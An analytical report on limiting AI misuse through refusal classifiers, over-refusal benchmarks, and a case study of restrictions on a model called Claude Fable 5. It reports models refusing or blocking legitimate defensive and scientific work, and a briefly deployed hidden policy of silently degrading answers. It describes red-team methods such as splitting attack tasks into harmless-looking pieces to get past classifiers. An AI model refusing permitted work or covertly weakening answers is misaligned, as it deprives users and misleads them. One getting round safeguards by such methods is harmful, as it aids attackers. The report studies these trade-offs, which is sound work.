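All of these methods require the developer to name the dangerous subject before training starts. Absorption reduces the number of documents that need a label, but the developer still has to choose a subject, such as biology, and label enough documents about it for the reserved weights to specialise. A developer can do this for a known or suspected danger, but not for an unforeseen one.

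Even a developer who suspects the right subject has to filter it out before there is a finished model to test. If tests later reveal a dangerous skill in some other field, filtering it out means training again, which is extremely expensive for the largest models. Adding a subject later is easier. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so they think a developer could restore the missing material fairly efficiently, although doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. An unsure developer therefore has reason to filter too much rather than too little, at least if it keeps control of the weights. However, the restored model may not be quite as good, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models learn a subject less well when it is added only after their main training.

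## Measurements of legitimate work refused

Restrictions on a finished model often block legitimate requests along with dangerous ones. Researchers can measure how often this happens by collecting requests known to be harmless and counting how many a system refuses.

### Why most blocked requests may be harmless

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. This happens even though the classifier is fairly accurate, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one.

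| Harmful requests per million | Coverage | False-positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 2% | 99 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

The top three rows describe the same classifier. Its precision rises from 2% to 66% only because harmful requests become more common. A developer that knows where harmful requests are concentrated, for example in a small group of suspicious accounts, can therefore get much better precision by using the classifier only there.

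The bottom two rows show what might happen if the developer moves the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request. Going from 80% to 95% coverage stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each additional harmful request stopped. Going from 95% to 99% blocks 3,750 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. If one harmful request would do more damage than 3,750 mistaken refusals, 99% coverage is still the best of the three settings, so a threshold with low precision isn't necessarily wrong.

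Tests often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless items, which makes precision look much better than it would be in practice. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of 100 genetic sequences that stood in for toxins and 18 of 100 benign ones, so 80% of its refusals were for the toxin group. If 100 requests in a million were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 0.04% of refusals would be for harmful requests.

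### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges with AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so its purpose was known and no refusal prevented an attack. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. The researchers work at the AI company Scale AI.

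Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models never refused to help with log analysis.

These figures define refusal broadly to include flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and vague answers that leave out usable detail. Scale Labs' own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and claims that degraded answers would raise it further, but according to the paper it summarizes, the 12.2% already includes them.

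Campbell and colleagues detected refusals with software that searched the answers for certain phrases. One was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain, so the rate for malware analysis may be too high. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand. They counted 35% as refusals, whereas the software counted 50%, so they concluded that their published rates are upper bounds.

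That conclusion is doubtful. The software marked only 12.2% of the full dataset as refusals, so a sample in which it marked 50% can't be representative. The published agreement figures imply that 65 of the 100 answers it marked were actual refusals, as were 5 of the 100 it didn't mark. If those proportions held throughout the dataset, the true rate would still be about 12%, because the missed refusals would roughly equal the answers wrongly marked. The overall rate may be about right, but the rates for particular tasks are less certain.

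Requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. The paper's headline finding, that such words make refusal 2.72 times as likely, comes from the ratio of these rates. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they were different requests, and the ones with attack words may have involved more sensitive tasks. The rates also imply that only about 5% of requests contained any of these words, so nearly nine in ten refusals must have had another cause.

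The researchers also tried to predict refusals from different kinds of information, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on attack words and statements of authorisation together scored only 0.57, while those based on a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have refused requests that generally resembled harmful ones, a resemblance that is hard for defenders to avoid.

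Saying that the work was authorised made refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that signalled authorisation, for example by mentioning the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers rewrote the authorised requests without those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models refused requests with both attack words and a claim of authorisation most often, at 50%, but the other figures imply that there were only about ten of these.

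Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to deceive them. That association could be useful if attackers make such claims more often than honest users do. But it means defenders can't resolve a model's uncertainty about them just by saying who they are. The study included no requests from attackers, so it couldn't measure coverage or show whether the models' caution was worthwhile.

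### Tests of over-refusal

Most research on over-refusal uses prompts written to test for it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces these tests to XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. A typical example is a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench later expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts, compared 32 models, and found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

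Current models score well on XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 on prompts from ten public test sets. Results for the three largest models are below. The first three sets contain harmless prompts, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

| Test set | Claude Opus 5: blocked by classifier | Claude Opus 5: refused by model | GPT-5.6 Sol: refused by model | Gemini 3.1 Pro: refused by model |
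|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| HarmBench | 34.6% | 59.7% | 71.2% | 91.6% |

The prompts in the harder sets were chosen because models tend to mistake them for harmful ones, so these rates don't measure how often models refuse ordinary users. They suggest, however, that the trade-off found with OR-Bench persists. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the fewest harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard but also the fewest harmful ones in HarmBench. Its figures exclude a small number of blocks by OpenAI's filters.

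About three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard came from its separate classifier, which a developer can adjust without retraining the model. Jordan also found that searching for typical refusal phrases can overstate or understate refusal rates. This method gave a rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, compared with 20.9% from two AI judges, and 7.0% for Opus 5, compared with 11.5% from the judges. This is another reason to be careful with the competition results.

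*RefusalBench* covers a single field, protein design, but has a better way to separate the subject from the task. It contains 47 groups of three prompts. Each group describes the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, for one from a dangerous pathogen, and for one from a toxin or a tightly controlled organism. A separate set of 15 prompts makes requests that any careful model should refuse. The researchers, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested 19 models, including these six:

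| Model | Refused: harmless protein | Refused: toxin or controlled organism | Refused: clearly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6. The test showed no improvement on requests in the two riskier categories, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. The test didn't include attackers who disguise their requests. The change might have helped against them, but Weidener and colleagues found no sign of such a benefit in their data.

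The paper ranks models by the gap between the first two columns, which puts Grok 4.20 first and Gemini 3.1 Pro well below it. This ranking is valid only if models should refuse the toxin prompts, but those prompts describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. If we instead compare harmless requests with clearly harmful ones, Gemini does nearly as well as Grok.

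Whether a refusal counts as a mistake therefore depends on what the developer meant to restrict. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use cybersecurity requests, handles this by scoring models against five policies. The strictest policy requires a model to refuse every request for code that demonstrates a flaw, and the most permissive requires it to comply with all such requests.

Papers on other subjects also report over-refusal. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, Anthropic's systems refused 64% of the items given to Claude Opus 5 and 41% of those given to Opus 5.5. The stated reason was almost always cyber content. Sixteen of the 20 models had no such refusals. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused nearly every case in a rare-disease test that three other models attempted in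 full.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave models choices between a certain reward and a gamble, and dropped Opus 5.5 from the analysis because it refused so often. On one task it refused 89% of the prompts when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain reward came first. The order of the options has nothing to do with danger, so the filter behind the refusals was clearly catching something other than its target. The filter gave no reason for its decisions, so the researchers couldn't find out what triggered it.

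### Whether better classifiers ease the trade-off

A more accurate classifier can reduce over-refusal without losing coverage. Anthropic has published results for two generations of classifiers that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the first in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted subjects, which includes harmless subjects such as school chemistry to limit over-refusal. They had a language model generate examples of both kinds, then used the examples to train one classifier that screens requests and another that screens answers and can stop an answer partway through.

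In automated tests of a version of the classifiers aimed at chemical weapons, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, including new kinds, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. The paper also reports that testers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. But they were testing a prototype with a much higher refusal rate, so the best evidence of robustness and the low refusal figure come from different systems.

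In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request. To save money, they then had a cheap classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses the protected model's internal activity to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines both scores.

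| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for requests and answers | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The probe is a practical use of a model's internals. It requires almost no extra computation, because it uses numbers the model has already computed. It also makes different mistakes from an external classifier, so the two work better together. Cunningham and colleagues needed only a detectable sign that the model was discussing the dangerous knowledge, so they didn't have to find which weights hold it.

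The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% measured for the paper's own version of the first-generation system. The paper also compares it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which makes the reduction look more than sevenfold. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The reduction in computation is much more impressive than the reduction in refusals.

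Coverage seems to have improved too, though the last figure in the table's third column is based on a single serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Expert testers outside the main programme found some for the system in the third row, with considerable effort.

A refusal rate of 0.05% amounts to 500 blocks per million requests. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the earlier example, precision would be at most 20%. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, it would be at most about 2.6%.

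An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a small group. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from scientists who study dangerous pathogens, and the classifier blocks half of those requests and no others. The overall refusal rate is then 0.05%, but the model is of little use to the scientists. This may partly explain why Anthropic's figures look so much better than those from *RefusalBench*. Cunningham and colleagues themselves found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

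Better classifiers have eased the trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate work on weapons-related subjects, where most users never ask about the restricted material. There is less reason to expect the same in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often send the same requests.

### Costs and benefits that nobody has counted

Refusal rates include only requests that people send. A researcher who expects a refusal may do the work by hand or drop the project, and neither decision shows up in the data. A fall in the refusal rate in ordinary traffic could therefore mean that the classifier has improved, or that the people it used to block have stopped asking.

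Counting refusals also gives them all equal weight. Someone using a chatbot can often carry on without the answer, but Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated research process stops the whole process. If each of 20 steps had an independent 2% chance of refusal, about a third of all runs would fail.

Some users respond to refusals by moving to less restricted models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) gives an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cloud model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate, so the company's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The switch delayed their response. Bianco argues that refusals slow defenders down, while attackers choose models that don't refuse.

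Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, and security firms have an interest in fewer limits on their tools. His article is useful testimony that the problem occurs, but it doesn't measure how often. If he is right that attackers can easily switch models, that also weakens the case for a broad restriction, as in the earlier example of substitution.

Users whose requests are refused have many other models to choose from. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face associated with the removal of safeguards, although 8,164 of them are compressed copies of other models. It also counts 1,643 software projects that use or recommend such models. These figures measure supply, not how many people use the models or whether they switched because of a refusal.

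Users who switch to open-weight models may not lose much capability, since these models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A broad restriction could therefore push some dangerous users and many harmless ones to models that no developer oversees.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how much harm refusals prevent. Blocking 95% of test attacks doesn't necessarily prevent 95% of the harm, because some real attackers would have failed even with the model's help and others could have found the same information elsewhere. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether cautious filters in biology stop meaningful assistance to attackers or mainly obstruct research. A developer choosing a threshold can estimate how many harmless requests will be blocked but has to guess how much harm each additional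 refusal prevents.

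## Claude Fable 5: a broad restriction narrowed in use

Anthropic had to guess where the risk lay when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology and many about cybersecurity, and the company admitted from the start that the restriction was broader than it wanted. Over the next three months it widened the restriction once, after the US government intervened, and narrowed it twice.

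Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Fable 5 therefore still has the dangerous skills, and the restrictions work on requests and answers.

### The restriction at launch

Anthropic's launch announcement lists three subjects that the classifiers looked for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier detected one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal by default but could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

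A fallback to a weaker model is milder than a refusal because honest users and attackers alike lose only the difference between the two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that this difference varied widely between tasks. In a test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, the figures were 83.8% and 78.1%. The fallback therefore withheld far more help with writing exploits than with reproducing known flaws.

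In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a small selection of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this narrow restriction was enough. Anthropic worried that well-resourced groups would seek the model's help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. For example, Mythos-class models could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell. They did this better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this. The skill is useful in gene therapy, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

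Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. So it suspected a dangerous capability but had not confirmed it, and it was no longer confident that it knew which biology questions were dangerous. It responded by restricting nearly the whole subject.

The other reason was speed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The system card likewise says that Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

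The broad classifier looks fairly narrow compared with the alternative, which was to withhold the whole model from the public, as Anthropic had done in April with an earlier Mythos model. People with no interest in biology or security got the new model two months before the biology classifier was ready to be narrowed. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to launch early. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch.

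### How the safety margin works

Anthropic sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

The margin catches some harmful requests that look safer than they are and gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier rates requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and Anthropic wants to stop everything that deserves a rating of 60 or more. An attacker finds a phrasing that lowers a request's rating by 20. If the classifier blocks at 60, a request that deserves 75 is rated 55 and passes. If it blocks at 40, it stops the same request. The trick then works only for requests that deserve ratings of 40 to 59, which are in the margin and probably harmless.

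With these invented numbers, the margin blocks every honest request that deserves a rating of 40 to 59, and a stronger jailbreak that lowered ratings by 30 would still get some harmful requests through. Widening the margin can stop stronger jailbreaks, and a developer can do this without knowing which jailbreak to expect.

Tests before launch suggest that the classifiers' coverage of cybersecurity was high. In a test of exploit writing, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had already done some work. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could split a task into smaller pieces and start again whenever a classifier blocked it. This attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short offensive tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards.

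Outside testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours, they developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the time taken to measure the safeguards' strength.

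### Complaints about blocked work

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. It published this figure on launch day, so the data must come from use before general release, and early users may have differed from later ones. A session can also contain many requests, so the figure doesn't measure the share of requests that the classifiers blocked.

The rate may also be much higher than average among biologists and security researchers. Dianne Na Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's models, said that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific or security work could go to Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). She also told Fortune (2026) that the classifiers might block some benign requests at first.

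Security researchers soon found examples. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads an offensive security research team at IBM, told SC Media that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that just asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. These are anecdotes from people who test the limits of such systems professionally, but Anthropic didn't dispute the general complaint, and wrote three days after the launch that many users found the safeguards overly broad.

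Anthropic's standard test of over-refusal did not reveal this problem. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the benign prompts in that test. The test covers sensitive subjects across 16 policy areas, so it may contain few of the biology or security questions that trigger the new classifiers. Also, in a fallback, Opus 4.8 answers instead, which presumably doesn't count as a refusal.

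### A limit that users couldn't see

The system card described a fourth restriction, on work that could speed up development of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. The restriction covered tasks such as building infrastructure for training very large models and designing specialised chips.

Unlike the other restrictions, this one was hidden from users. The original passage, reproduced in Willison (2026), says that the safeguards would not be visible and that Fable 5 would give worse answers instead of falling back to another model. A longer extract in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists the methods: changing the prompt, using steering vectors (which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the restriction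 to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

This restriction was very narrow by share of traffic. But if those organisations sent no more requests than average, it would have affected roughly 30% of their work. The proportion would be lower if they were heavy users, as AI developers probably are.

Researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared it would hinder people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Anthropic's stated targets didn't include such work, but nobody outside the company could have checked whether the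 classifier restricted only those targets.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as they did for the other subjects. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

The protest was largely about honesty, but secrecy also makes it harder to target a restriction precisely. Users who get a notice can complain that the classifier made a mistake, but those who get a deliberately weakened answer may blame the model or the question, or may not notice and rely on the answer. Anthropic had promised to improve this safeguard's precision after launch, but secrecy would have deprived it of one of the best ways to find out where precision was poor.

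### The directive of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July.

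The directive named one group of users, but everyone lost access because Anthropic didn't know who belonged to that group. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality. Such checks would have let Anthropic comply without a general shutdown. But nationality would still have been a poor sign of danger, since most foreign users had no plans to attack anyone and a criminal with an American passport would have kept access. The order makes more sense if the government was mainly worried about foreign states.

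The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. The government cited national security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order.

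Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all releases of advanced models, because every company's safeguards have similar weaknesses. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

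Anthropic also claimed that Fable 5 had revealed nothing unusual. In its tests, many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the examples in the report gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The results don't show whether a more determined user could have produced something worse with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but Anthropic ran the tests and had an obvious interest in the answer.

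### Redeployment with a wider filter

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often.

The 99% figure measures coverage of only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier, so it is weak evidence about coverage of techniques that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic also maintained that the behaviour in question was routine defensive work from inside the safety margin. If so, the additional requests that the new classifier blocked were almost all harmless. Its main benefit may have been ending the shutdown, which mattered a great deal to users even if the classifier prevented little harm.

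According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had sent the letter. The researchers' assessment is some outside support for the safeguards' strength, but Anthropic reported it, and it doesn't cover how much legitimate work the safeguards blocked.

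Soon afterwards, Anthropic published the rules that its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to follow. They sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit writing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
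| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow |

Under these rules, the block Suiche reported on writing secure code was a mistake. The block on authorised penetration tests was intentional, even though Anthropic accepts that security professionals routinely run such tests.

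The rules on finding flaws depend on what other models can do. If several widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, since blocking Fable 5 from doing so would hinder defenders and barely slow attackers. This applies the substitution argument from decision theory to a single product. The argument gives Anthropic a reason to relax the restriction as competing models improve, even if Fable 5 doesn't change. But the argument is hard to apply to an individual request, because a classifier usually can't tell how difficult a flaw will be to find before anyone has found it.

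### The biology revision

On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the biology restriction. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

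In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and help health professionals more with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

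The narrowing most helped people whose questions had little to do with the original worry. Researchers in subjects that were still restricted had to use a weaker model or apply for special access. This may be unavoidable with a filter on requests, because someone who wanted to cause harm could describe work very similar to a legitimate researcher's. Anthropic points out that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

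Anthropic published no rate of missed harmful requests with the revision. If the new classifier catches every harmful request that the old one did, with 85% fewer fallbacks, its precision has risen almost sevenfold. But the 85% drop could also include some dangerous requests that the classifier now misses. A large loss of coverage seems unlikely, since most of what Anthropic unblocked was everyday medical and educational material and the sensitive research subjects stayed blocked. Without a figure for missed requests, though, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a greater tolerance of risk.

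The order of events fits the earlier argument for restricting first and learning later. The feared harm was catastrophic, while the harm from the restriction was limited and easy to reverse because Anthropic ran the model itself. Anthropic also narrowed the restriction within the "weeks or months" it gave as the likely delay. The broad restriction would have been harder to defend as temporary if it had stayed in place for years, and it still applies to virologists.

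### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Opus 5, a less capable model that it released before the biology revision. Opus 5 has no fallback for biology, chemistry or other life sciences because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In cybersecurity, users can use it to scan source code for flaws but not to generate exploits.

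Fable 5.1, which replaced Fable 5 as Anthropic's most capable general model on 1 September, has the same rule for source code. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies distribute to customers. The form of the software is a clue to who is asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, whereas attackers often have only the binary.

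It is an imperfect clue. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries, and attackers can read the source code of open-source software as easily as anyone else. But capability tests give another reason to allow searches for flaws:

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found at least a crash | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
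| Open-source targets where it gained full control of the program's flow | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The three models were about equally good at finding flaws, but the two Mythos models were much better at exploiting them. Once Opus 5 was generally available, blocking Fable 5.1 from finding flaws in source code would have withheld very little from attackers, while blocking exploits still withheld a lot. In this case, Anthropic gained useful targeting knowledge by comparing what the models could do, without anyone needing to know how they did it.

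Anthropic reports that the Fable 5.1 classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in its own test of cyber coverage. They blocked significantly less defensive coding than the Fable 5 classifiers, but still triggered more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic kept the biology safeguards unchanged and chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable.

The narrower rule left some room for attackers who break a task into harmless-looking parts. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours on this and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic classed one as permitted work. In the other ten, the testers never told Fable 5.1 their overall aim and asked for things like repairs, explanations and small tools. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the other four succeeded only after a second, weaker model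 supplied the critical steps.

Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results by themselves, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little, but it gives no test results to support this. Even if Anthropic is right, a filter that checks each request separately cannot easily stop such attacks without also blocking the repairs and explanations that defenders need. Blocking a broad subject would stop more attacks but would bring back the problems users had in June.

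### Where the targeting knowledge came from

Anthropic could make both revisions without finding out where Fable 5 stores its knowledge of viruses or its skill at writing exploits. In biology, experts wrote better rules about which questions were harmless. In cybersecurity, the company combined written rules with comparisons between models and examples of real use. To check Fable 5.1 for false positives, it sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions.

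Real traffic is a better guide to users' needs than test prompts, although it leaves out people who have stopped asking. A language model that sorts the sessions may also make some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Anthropic wrote the rules, chose the samples and reported the results, so the evidence for the improvement in precision comes almost entirely from Anthropic itself.

The models' internals did help with detection. The first stage of the cybersecurity safeguard is a probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues used for weapons-related requests, and it is trained on labelled examples. Anthropic began with a collection of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks generated by automated testers. The probe can detect a kind of request that people have already decided to restrict, but it doesn't identify which kinds are dangerous.

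To learn from how the models were used, Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including that of business customers, to be kept for 30 days. This was partly to detect new attacks and partly to identify false positives. Anthropic admitted that the policy had real drawbacks with customers. By September it was introducing new safeguards for businesses, which it said could match the protection of keeping no data while still letting it police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

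## Limiting who may use a model, and pausing work after incidents

Fable 5's classifiers have to classify each request by its text. Anthropic avoids much of that problem with Mythos 5 by deciding in advance who may use the model. A developer that restricts by user needs to know which people to restrict instead of which requests.

### Approving people instead of requests

A developer often can't tell from a request's wording who sent it, and a user's claim to be authorised doesn't prove that they are. With an approval programme, the developer gets better evidence by checking an applicant's identity, employer or purpose once, then applies looser limits to everything that person asks.

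Suppose 10,000 people want help with writing exploits, and 100 of them are attackers. Refusing everyone gives 100% coverage and 1% precision, counting people instead of requests. If the developer instead approves 90% of the honest users and 10% of the attackers, it blocks 990 honest users and 90 attackers. Coverage drops to 90%, but precision rises to 8.3%, and 8,910 honest users can get help.

A very selective programme improves precision much less. If the developer approves only 990 honest users and one attacker, coverage is 99% but precision is 1.1%, barely higher than if it refused everyone.

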